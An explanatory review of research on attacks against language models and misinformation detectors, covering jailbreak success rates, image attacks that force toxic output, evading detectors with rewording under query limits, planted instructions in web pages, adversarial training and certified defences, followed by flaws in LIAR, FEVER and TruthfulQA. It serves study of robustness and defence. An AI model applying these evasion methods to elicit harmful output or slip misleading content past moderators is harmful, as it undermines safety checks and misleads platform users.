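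Some successful attacks look like careless typing mistakes. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the alterations that scored best against their small neural network and classed 16% as typographic. In one of these, changing a comma after an actor's name to a question mark reversed the network's answer on whether a man had directed a film. Another 29% kept the meaning entirely, for example by changing "homes" to "houses".

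These examples prove that an innocent slip can change an answer, but they don't give the frequency, because a program had searched for them. If a share $f$ of small variants causes an error, one random slip does so with probability $f$, while somebody who can try $k$ random variants succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

For $f = 0.1\%$, this probability is 5% after 50 tries and 63% after 1,000. A real attacker usually does better by using the model's responses to choose which changes to pursue. The same model could therefore work well enough for users who make accidental typos but be unsafe against a persistent attacker. Even without an attacker, a service that received a million such typos would make about 1,000 errors.

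### Why a failed attack is not proof of robustness

The worst-case error defined earlier takes the maximum over every allowed change. An actual test covers only the changes that some attack happens to try. If $S$ is that smaller set, then

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y).$$

A successful attack therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, but an attack may fail only because it is weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure how weak an attack is.

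Carlini and colleagues asked whether chat models tuned to be helpful and avoid harmful output still avoid it when somebody chooses the worst possible input. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a particular toxic word, which is easy to check automatically and poses the same measurement problem as an error of fact. They ran two published attack programs, ARCA and GBDA, and let each control up to 30 tokens of the user's message. The programs could not change the rest of the conversation or the markers that separate speakers' turns.

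Vicuna was the only one of the three models tuned against toxic output. ARCA succeeded against it in 6% of cases when the hostile tokens came before the user's question and in 8% when they came after. GBDA never exceeded 1%. Against GPT-2, an older model without such tuning, ARCA's rates were 67% and 84%.

ARCA's results for the third model, LLaMA, don't fit well with the idea that tuning made Vicuna robust. LLaMA had no explicit training against toxic output, yet ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time with tokens before the question, a lower rate than for Vicuna. With tokens after the question, it succeeded 61% of the time, a much higher rate than for Vicuna. This suggests that the success rates depended heavily on the attack's capabilities.

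Carlini and colleagues therefore built test cases with known solutions. They used GPT-2 because the construction requires an enormous number of trials. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different short sequences in front of it, and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", for instance, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the likely next token is a closing bracket. Their targets were continuations with a probability of about one in a million, and an attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target. The targets were harmless, but an attack that can't find a harmless continuation is unlikely to be a reliable test of whether a harmful one exists.

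| Tokens the attack may use, relative to the original test | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction. ARCA, the better of the two attacks, missed almost 90% of the solutions, and it still missed about 70% when given ten times as many tokens.

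One can calculate how little such a failure should change one's mind. Suppose one thinks it equally likely that a damaging input exists for some prompt or that none does. An attack that finds 11.1% of existing solutions then fails. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a damaging input exists is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.889}{0.5 \times 0.889 + 0.5} \approx 47\%,$$

down from 50%. The success rate against Vicuna need not equal that on GPT-2 test cases, but Carlini and colleagues expected a tuned model to be harder to attack, which would make a failure even less informative.

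Attacks using images worked more reliably than attacks using text. Carlini and colleagues attacked four versions of three open models that accept both pictures and text, and the altered pictures produced the chosen toxic output every time. The attacks had no strict limit on the size of the alterations, but small ones were enough. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, generated its text using Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so a language model that had withstood nearly all the text attacks failed reliably when the attacker could alter pictures.

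A picture can put Vicuna into an internal state that no sequence of words would produce, so the pictures do not quite prove that a text could do the same damage. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text attack could make tuned models produce harmful output. Later text attacks confirmed this, and even leading models remained vulnerable to them, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

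A defence can also make an attack fail without making the model much less vulnerable. Chen and colleagues studied safety detectors that randomly alter a text before judging it. Some of these appeared to be more than 60% robust to 20 appended tokens. But 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request read as harmless, so the true figure should be low. The randomness had mostly made it harder for the attack to find tokens that would fool the detector.

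### Detectors of false and misleading content

People who write misleading posts have a reason to look for such weaknesses, since a platform's detector may block what they write. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built BODEGA, a benchmark that simulates attempts to evade detection in four tasks. They trained four detectors for each task and ran eight existing attack programs against them. The smallest detector, a network of about a million parameters, was clearly the most vulnerable. The others were BERT, a language model from 2018, and two sizes of Google's Gemma, from 2024.

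When an attack reverses the detector's decision, BODEGA scores it by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how similar the new text is to the original in meaning and one for how similar it is in spelling. A failed attack scores zero. The attack's overall score is the average over all items, so a higher score means a more vulnerable detector. The table shows the best attack's score at getting misleading content past a detector that had originally caught it.

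| Task | What the detector reads | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | One sentence | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | A post and its replies | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes from fact-checking alone, where attacks had a combined score of 0.52 on Gemma and 0.41 on BERT. It doesn't mean that 27% more decisions changed. On hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma model was much harder to fool than BERT. It was also harder to fool on propaganda in a second set of tests, which counted any reversed decision as a success. The results are good evidence that a bigger, newer model is not automatically more robust, but they only weakly suggest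 that it is more fragile.

In fact-checking, a model that is more accurate on ordinary inputs can be less robust to altered ones. Gemma 7B was better than BERT at judging unaltered claims but more vulnerable to altered ones. A platform worried mainly about attack would have chosen the wrong model if it had compared only their accuracy on an ordinary test set.

Several of these detectors have little to use besides cues. In the hyperpartisan news task, an article's label comes from its publisher's known bias, and the detector can't use outside sources, so it has to rely on writing style. An attacker can change the style without changing any of the claims.

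Some of the attacks that BODEGA counts as successful may not have caused errors. Of the 80 top-scoring alterations that Przybyła and colleagues read, about one in six had changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. In one of them, the evidence described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a film from 1986, and the attack changed the year in the claim from 1986 to 1987. The detector stopped accepting the claim, and BODEGA recorded a successful attack. But the altered claim was false, so the detector was right. Automatic measures of similarity can easily miss a one-digit change, even though it may determine whether a claim is true.

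### Rewording under a query limit

BODEGA doesn't limit how many versions of a text an attacker can try, and for long texts the attacks used hundreds or thousands of tries per item. A social media platform would probably block a user long before that. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024; final version November 2025) therefore allowed only 50 tries per item in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, after estimating that platforms accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user.

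The TREPAT system uses general-purpose language models to reword the text. One version submits whole rewordings, and another makes smaller changes that stay closer to the original. The table shows the share of BERT's decisions reversed by each version and by BERT-ATTACK, an older program that swaps single words.

| Task | Average length | Word swaps | Whole rewordings | Smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
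| Propaganda | 24 words | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5% | 17% | 14% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% | 30% | 19% |

A limit of 50 tries was a very effective defence against the older program, BERT-ATTACK. On hyperpartisan news, BERT-ATTACK reversed an average of 90% of decisions across the four BODEGA detectors when its tries were unlimited, but with 50 tries it reversed none of the BERT detector's decisions. Rewording restored part of the success lost under the limit because each try changes more of the text. However, whole rewordings often drift from the original. On propaganda, their similarity in meaning averaged only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the smaller changes.

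Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts without knowing which program had produced each one. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT better at preserving the meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. For fact-checking, however, they found the older programs' wording more natural. The linguists were choosing the better of two alterations, so their preferences don't show how many of TREPAT's successful alterations kept the original meaning.

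The simulation also tells TREPAT the detector's exact confidence after each try, whereas platforms normally let a user learn only whether the post went through. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion chose this design so that companies could test their own detectors with the method but outsiders could not easily use it against them. The percentages in the table are therefore probably higher than an outsider would achieve with the same method. An attacker who learns from earlier posts, or obtains a copy of the detector, could do better.

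All of these detectors are small by the standards of 2026. The figures apply to inexpensive classifiers that can screen large numbers of posts, not to current chat models that can look up a claim. People notice many of the alterations that fool a classifier. For these systems, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion recommend letting the detector decide which posts human moderators should see first and leaving the final decision to the moderators.

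### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which trains the model to reduce its worst-case error. In practice, developers attack the current model, add the altered examples to the training data with their correct labels, train again, and repeat. Zaremba and colleagues explain that the weak point is the set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. Developers can train only against changes they have thought of, so attackers can look for changes outside that set.

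Howe and colleagues examined whether larger models need adversarial training less, or benefit from it more. In the first version of their study, from July 2024, they turned models from the open Pythia family into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, greater size helped only slightly and unreliably. Starting from a slightly different point late in pretraining could change robustness as much as a tenfold increase in size. With adversarial training, which they tested on models of up to 909 million parameters, larger models became robust after fewer rounds and ended up more robust.

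The 2025 version covers more tasks and adds Qwen2.5, a stronger family of models, in sizes up to 14 billion parameters. Its results confirm that size alone does not reliably protect a model from attack. When models judged whether a film review was positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

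Adversarial training was far more dependable. On several tasks it reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. But Howe and colleagues now describe the advantage of size more cautiously. Larger models need fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but they need more computing power. If they start out more robust than smaller models, they stay ahead without widening the gap.

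One of the original findings reversed in later experiments. In 2024, training against a weak attack that used random tokens protected models above 100 million parameters quite well against a much stronger attack, but helped smaller models little. In the 2025 experiments, the small models benefited more. The effect evidently depends on details of the set-up, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

Protection also depended on where the hostile text appeared. Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers against hostile text at the end of a message. Large models kept most of their protection when the text came slightly earlier, with a tenth of the message still to follow. No model of any size was reliably protected when the text came at the very beginning, a case that the set $\Delta$ used in training had not included.

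Attackers can spend more on computing too. For the spam task, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model on which the defender has spent an amount $D$ on adversarial training. The relation is roughly a power law,

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's effort would increase the effort an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their effort would have the advantage. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested, but larger models increased the effort needed for attack relative to defence. If that trend continued, defenders of a sufficiently large model would eventually have the advantage, though this is an extrapolation from models that are small by current standards.

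### Giving the model more time to reason

Adversarial training happens before anybody uses the model. Reasoning models offer another possible defense during use, because they write out intermediate steps before answering and their developers or users can let them write more. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether writing more steps makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without adversarially training them for the tasks or giving them information about the attacks.

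More reasoning time helped a great deal when right and wrong were clear-cut. In one test, models had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a different word. In most settings, the attack's success rate fell to zero as reasoning time increased. The attacker didn't change the facts on the page, however, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still rely on a page whose facts were wrong.

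Extra reasoning helped much less where the rules were vague. It made little difference when an attacker rephrased a forbidden request until it looked innocent, partly because it was then unclear whether answering broke any rule. Much misleading content is probably ambiguous in the same way, since a post can mislead through emphasis or omission without stating anything false.

Models that reasoned for longer were harder for human attackers to break. Forty testers needed 11 attempts on average to make o1-preview break a content rule at the lowest of five reasoning levels, and about 23 at the highest. The average stayed around 16 across the three levels in between. At least some attempts succeeded at every level.

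In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues found similar gains in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when it could write 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75% when it could write 16,000. The prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, and Wu and colleagues think the extra reasoning mainly helped the models apply this rule. Extra reasoning had almost no effect on how the models handled requests for harmful content, where no simple rule determines the right response.

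Longer reasoning can even be a liability if the attacker can see it. Suppose each token of reasoning has a small independent probability $p$ of revealing something that should stay secret. The probability that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues observed the same tendency when they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. By that measure, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk, but some remains if the model can call outside tools while it reasons.

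More reasoning did little to protect against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues reported that it consistently helped a version of o1 that accepts images, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gain was small, with the attacks' success rate falling from 46% to 39% and then levelling off.

In October 2025, McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning helps only as far as training has prepared the model to read the attacked input correctly. They tested this on a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that accepts images. Extra reasoning did little for the original model, but the same extra reasoning improved accuracy considerably after they adversarially trained the part that processes images. In one example, the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the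 original model described the snout as absent, which led to a wrong answer.

This would explain why planted instructions are comparatively easy to handle. They are ordinary sentences, which the model reads correctly and can then ignore. More thinking does little to help a model that has misperceived its input. However, this explanation rests mainly on experiments with images, and it is unclear whether strange-looking text behaves the same way.

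### What a guarantee can cover

Since a failed attack proves so little, Chen and colleagues also looked for mathematical guarantees. The basic idea is to have a detector judge many randomly altered copies of a text and average the verdicts. In the simplest version, the system hides each token with probability $m$. Two texts that differ in $d$ tokens become identical whenever all $d$ of those tokens are hidden, which happens with probability $m^d$. If $g(x)$ is the average probability of a "harmful" verdict for the original text and $g(x')$ the one for the altered text, then

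$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - (1-m^d).$$

Suppose the detector hides 90% of the tokens, gives the original text a score of 95%, and flags anything above 50%. Changing any five tokens can lower the score by at most 41 points, to 54%, so the text stays flagged whatever the attack. But a sixth change could take the score below 50%, and the detector has to score the text from only a tenth of its tokens.

Using a related method that replaces tokens at random, Chen and colleagues proved that a detector of harmful requests based on GPT-4o would give the same classification after changes to about two tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama 3 8B, they proved this for about six tokens, but only for changes within a fixed stretch at the end of the text. An attacker who rewords a whole paragraph changes far more tokens than these guarantees cover.

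Such a guarantee also assumes that changing a few tokens should never change the verdict. This is reasonable for a request for help building a weapon, which stays dangerous when slightly reworded. It is often wrong for factual claims, because changing 1986 to 1987 can make a true statement false. A fact-checker with this guarantee for every claim would certainly miss some errors.

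## Why did early misinformation benchmarks give weak and misleading results?

Models scored badly on early misinformation benchmarks, partly because many items left out information that anyone would need to judge them. Higher scores were also a poor guide to real use, because a system could do well by relying on shortcuts.

Three of the best-known benchmarks are LIAR (2017), FEVER (2018) and TruthfulQA (2021). The first results on all three were low.

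| Benchmark | Task | Score for comparison | Best original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Give a political statement one of six truth ratings | 20.8% for always choosing the most common rating | 27.4% |
| FEVER | Label a claim as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia, and cite the evidence | About 33% for guessing the label | 50.9% for the label alone, 31.9% if the evidence must also be right |
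| TruthfulQA | Answer a question without stating anything false | 94% for a person | 58% |

### Short claims without evidence

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. PolitiFact's editors rate statements as true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false or "pants on fire". One item is Donald Trump's remark that gross domestic product is "never below zero", which the editors rated "pants on fire" because growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years.

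The editors could look up the economic statistics, but Wang's classifiers saw only the statement, about 18 words on average, and in some versions details such as the speaker's party, job and record. The best classifier reached 27.0% accuracy from the words alone, and adding all the extra details raised this only to 27.4%. Some statements could not be judged without research. For example, a claim that newly elected Republican senators had pledged to abolish food stamps was false because it came from a satirical website, which nobody could tell from the sentence.

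The scoring made the results look even worse because it penalized a system as much for calling a half-true statement mostly true as for calling an outright lie true. Wang gives no human score for the same task, so it is unclear how far above 27% a person could score given only the statement.

The speaker's record could also reveal the answer, because it counts how often the speaker has received each rating below "true", including for the statement under test. Wang warned researchers to subtract the current rating first. Otherwise, the record of a speaker with only one statement would reveal that statement's rating.

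Progress on the original task was slow. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) found only three other results that used six ratings and no speaker details. The best, from 2020, was 34.5%.

### Finding the evidence

FEVER includes evidence, but the system has to find it. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims based on a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia, many deliberately altered. Annotators separately labelled each claim and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. One claim reads "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." To support it, a system needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

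The best original system fetched five pages, picked five sentences from them and then judged the claim. The five pages contained all the necessary evidence for only 55% of the decidable claims, and the five sentences contained it for 44%. When Thorne and colleagues gave the same classifier the right sentences, it labelled 81% of claims correctly, compared with 52% for the full system on the same development data. Finding the evidence was therefore a bigger problem for the system than judging claims from it.

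The strict score of 31.9% is hard to interpret because a program that always answered "not enough information" would have scored 33.3%. A third of the test claims have that label, which requires no evidence. Such a program would be useless, so the strict score alone is a poor way to compare systems.

Some answers were also wrongly recorded as errors. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 cases in which the system's label or evidence had been marked wrong. In 22% of them, the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed.

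### Questions that attract misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

If a misconception is common in a model's training data, the model's most probable answer may be false. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. They expected larger models to produce more of them, because larger models reproduce the patterns of their training data more closely. The results fit this prediction. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

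Lin and colleagues also chose questions in a way that lowered GPT-3's score. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. Some questions may therefore exploit peculiarities of GPT-3, such as trouble with unusual phrasing, rather than misconceptions. Its score of 58% on these questions is weak evidence of how often it made false statements in ordinary use.

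The human score of 94% came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, whereas GPT-3 had to answer from memory. But Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, which favoured the model, since one that always said it would score 100%. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

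### Guessing the label from the claim

FEVER was supposed to test whether a system could check a claim against evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label the claims without showing it any evidence. It got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A leading system that saw the evidence scored only about 8 points higher.

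Certain phrases in a claim predicted its label. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to". Annotators had often made a true claim false by negating it. Thorne and colleagues had anticipated this during trials and changed the annotation software to discourage simple negations, but the change was evidently not enough. The test claims came from the same process, so the same phrases predicted their labels too.

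To test whether the classifier could have relied on prior knowledge of the facts, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. The model scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so prior knowledge of words helped only slightly, and most of the advantage over guessing came from the claims themselves.

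They then built a test on which the shortcut can't work. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that had the same relation but stated a contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives four combinations:

| Claim | Evidence describes Tim Roth as | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | English | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | American | Supported |
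| Tim Roth is an English actor | American | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | English | Refuted |

Each claim appears once with each label. A classifier that uses only the claim must give the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time.

The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, less than nine points above guessing. BERT, which was given the evidence this time, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

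BERT's score may also have fallen because much of the new evidence is false in the real world. One passage says Aristotle never set foot in Athens, but BERT had learned from Wikipedia that he lived there. It may have classified some pairs using what it learned in pretraining instead of the passage. But a much simpler model without BERT's pretraining fell just as far, from 80.8% to 55.9%, so the shortcut is more likely to be the main cause.

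Systems did make some use of the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. But on a version of LIAR that pairs each claim with a second sentence, the same model did better with the claim alone.

### Items that no one can judge and valid answers marked wrong

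Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, checked many datasets for problems of this kind. Eight people judged 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and each found that at least half the claims could not be properly assessed without a search. Some claims could not be assessed even with a search. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator it refers to. FEVER met the researchers' threshold, which was that a person with web search could judge at least 75% of the claims, but LIAR and most of the other datasets did not.

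Such items put a ceiling on accuracy. If a share $u$ of the items can't be judged, and guessing is right on a share $c$ of those, then even a perfect fact-checker can expect to score only

$$1 - u + uc.$$

When half the items are impossible to answer and guessing gets one in five of those right, the highest expected score is 60%. A system that scores higher has probably found a shortcut.

Thibault and colleagues also found many shortcuts. In TruthSeeker2023, a dataset of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician other than Trump is labelled false. In two other datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the true and false tweets came from different periods. A simple classifier that saw only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number, which reveal roughly when it was posted, scored above 80%. GPT-4, which had to judge the content, scored 67% on one and 56% on the other. These are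 F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of items of each kind that it finds. Choosing a detector by its score on these two datasets would therefore have meant choosing the classifier that never saw the tweets' text.

Labels can also be too crude for a model that explains its answers. One FEVER claim is "Vietnam is a place". GPT-4 objected that Vietnam is not just a place but a country, and its answer was marked wrong. Two people read 100 of the FEVER answers marked wrong and agreed that the reasoning was valid in 38 and invalid in 34. On LIAR-New, a later set of PolitiFact statements, the reasoning was valid in 55 of 100 answers marked wrong. Only one of 100 LIAR-New answers marked right rested on invalid reasoning.

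Disputable labels matter most when scores are high. If a model matches 89% of the labels and 38% of its mismatches are valid, about 93% of its answers are defensible. A gap of two or three points between two good models may therefore come entirely from disputable labels.

### Known answers and old answers

In the same study, GPT-4 had overall F1 scores of 89% on FEVER and 51% on LIAR, again without any training on either dataset. The LIAR score can't be compared with Wang's 27.4%, because Thibault and colleagues merged the six ratings into fewer classes. The study used GPT-4-0125, a January 2024 model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so these scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

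GPT-4's results show that FEVER had stopped measuring what it was built to measure. The hardest part of the original task was finding evidence, but GPT-4 scored 89.2% without a web search tool and 88.6% with one.

One explanation for the 89% score is that the model had learned the relevant facts from Wikipedia. Another is contamination, since FEVER's claims and labels had been public for years and may have been in the training data. Thibault and colleagues warn that much of the data they tested could have been in the training data, but they did not measure how much. The two explanations can't be separated from the score alone, because a model that had memorised half the test and got 78% of the rest right would also score 89%.

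Fixed labels cause a different problem, because facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player won in July 2019. A test with labels from June 2017 would mark an up-to-date model wrong for rejecting this claim. A classifier that treats "failed to" as a sign of falsehood would have been wrong about the claim until her victory and right ever since, without any knowledge of the result.

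Some of TruthfulQA's questions have the same weakness, because a change in the law or in technology could make their reference answers wrong. Examples include the questions about which relatives you may not marry in California and what rules all artificial intelligences "currently" follow.

### New datasets and later months

Testing a detector on material from a different source shows more directly whether its score predicts how well it will work in real use. In *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on each of 11 public datasets of true and false content, then tested them on the other ten. Accuracy averaged 84% on held-out items from the same dataset but only 54%, close to guessing, on the other datasets. For detectors trained on CoAID, a collection of articles about COVID-19, it fell from 97% to 60%.

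Suprem and colleagues attribute these falls to outdated knowledge, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The datasets also differ in format (tweets, headlines or articles) and in how their makers defined misinformation. When the researchers tested detectors only on datasets with similar content, the average rose slightly, to 58%.

Their second experiment better isolates the effect of time. They collected tweets about COVID-19 over 25 months from January 2020 and trained detectors on the first three months. New variants and conspiracy theories kept appearing, and accuracy declined in later months. The accuracy of detectors that used only the text fell towards that of random guessing. Detectors that also used information such as how often people had shared a tweet declined more slowly.

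The labels in that experiment are a weak point. People labelled about 400 tweets per month, but the test used a far larger set that Suprem and colleagues labelled automatically by combining the outputs of other detectors. They had trained those detectors on fixed datasets of the same kind, so some of the decline may reflect labels that became less reliable over time.

### New events, topics and publishers

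Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, separated several kinds of shift within one collection of 4.2 million cleaned news articles, published by 488 outlets between 2017 and 2022. They took each article's label from its publisher's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers. They then trained a detector based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on part of the collection and tested it on articles of a kind it had not seen.

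They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is less sensitive than accuracy to how many articles are unreliable:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of unreliable and reliable articles that the detector labels correctly. $FP$ is the number of reliable articles it wrongly flags, and $FN$ is the number of unreliable articles it misses. Random guessing scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1.

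| What the detector had not seen in training | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on the unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Certain topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Certain publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
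| Other "questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The detector's score did not drop on COVID-19. This only appears to contradict the results on tweets, because the two studies tested different abilities. In *Yesterday's News*, the label depends on who published an article, and publishers mostly covered the pandemic in their usual style. A detector that had learned those styles could keep its score without recognising any false claims about the virus. In the tweet study, the detector had to deal with claims that nobody had made before.

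Changes of publisher reduced performance more, especially across political lines. The detector did worst when trained on centre and left-leaning publishers and tested on right-leaning ones. Unreliable articles in the collection come disproportionately from right-leaning publishers, so the detector probably also had fewer examples of unreliable news to learn from. Removing the "questionable" sources also hurt performance. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that these sites imitate reputable news, whereas conspiracy sites write about distinctive subjects and are easier to recognise.

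The figure for other years is harder to interpret. Detectors trained on any year from 2020 to 2022 did about equally well on the other two. They scored worst on articles from 2017, which suggests that age alone was not the cause. Detectors also did better across years that shared more publishers, so a changing mix of outlets may explain some of the apparent effect of time.

An experiment with fewer publishers helps explain the high scores on older datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher of each type in the training data, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles. The gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar publishers widened from about 0.1 to 0.5. With so few outlets, a detector can score well by learning to tell them apart. Many earlier datasets drew their true stories from a handful of mainstream outlets, and their makers could not have noticed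 the problem from the score.

The collection's labels are rough because each article takes its publisher's rating, so even a weather report from an unreliable publisher counts as unreliable. When the researchers read 157 articles from a range of publishers, they judged only 30 to be probably or certainly not credible, though 26 of those came from publishers rated unreliable. The results are therefore better evidence of how well detectors work on new publishers than of how well they identify individual falsehoods.

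General-purpose models did not clearly solve the problem. Llama 3 8B scored 0.25 without training on the task. In a later comparison on 28,000 articles, the trained detector scored 0.41, while two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek's reasoning model, scored 0.46 and 0.52. Their written reasoning often included prior information about the people and outlets quoted, so the articles probably did not test them on unfamiliar material.

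### Predicting the next period

If misinformation changes from one period to the next, a detector might learn the pattern of change. MISDER, a system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Variety Is the Spice of Life*, attempts this in three steps. It first trains a BERT detector on all past articles. It then freezes the detector and, for each past period, learns a separate set of 32 vectors, which are meant to capture the circumstances of that period. It adds these to the start of the detector's input, before the article, as if they were extra words. Finally, a second model learns how the vectors have changed over time and predicts a set for the next period.

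The training articles ran up to 2017 and the test articles were from 2018.

| Dataset | Measure | BERT alone | Best version of MISDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (Chinese social media) | Accuracy | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Weibo | F1 for false items | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | Accuracy | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| GossipCop | F1 for false items | 66.6% | 69.0% |

The gains are consistent but small. Calling every Weibo item true would already give an accuracy of about 80%. The F1 scores are therefore more informative, and by that measure both systems still had a lot of trouble with false items. The researchers also used other Weibo items from 2018 to decide when to stop training, but a developer preparing for an unknown future would not have such items.

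Part of the motivation for MISDER is that the same text can be true at one time and false at another. One of the paper's examples is a report that Trump won a majority in the Electoral College, labelled real in 2016 and fake in 2020. The text describes narrow victories in specific states, so it is still a correct account of the 2016 election, but it doesn't give a date. The experiment tests whether a detector still works on newer articles. It doesn't test cases where a text's label changes, because each article in the two datasets has a single fixed label.

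Such forecasts also can't contain the outcomes of later events. Vectors extrapolated from 2017 may reflect a trend in how people write false stories, but checking a claim about a 2018 event still requires evidence of what happened. Seven months into 2026, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still listed the move beyond static detection accuracy as an open challenge.

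### What the benchmarks made possible

These faults are easier to see now because the benchmarks were public and large enough to study. Before LIAR, the comparable public dataset that Wang describes had 221 statements, too few to train a classifier. LIAR also links each rating to PolitiFact's analysis and sources, so anyone can check why a statement received its label. FEVER goes further and marks the sentences that support or refute a claim. Thorne and colleagues needed these annotations to show that their system failed mainly at finding evidence.

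Researchers could also repair some of the faults. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* describes a public competition in 2018 in which annotators checked evidence that competing systems had found but the dataset lacked. The organisers used these checks to extend the evidence in the test set, which made systems less likely to lose points for finding something the original annotators had missed.

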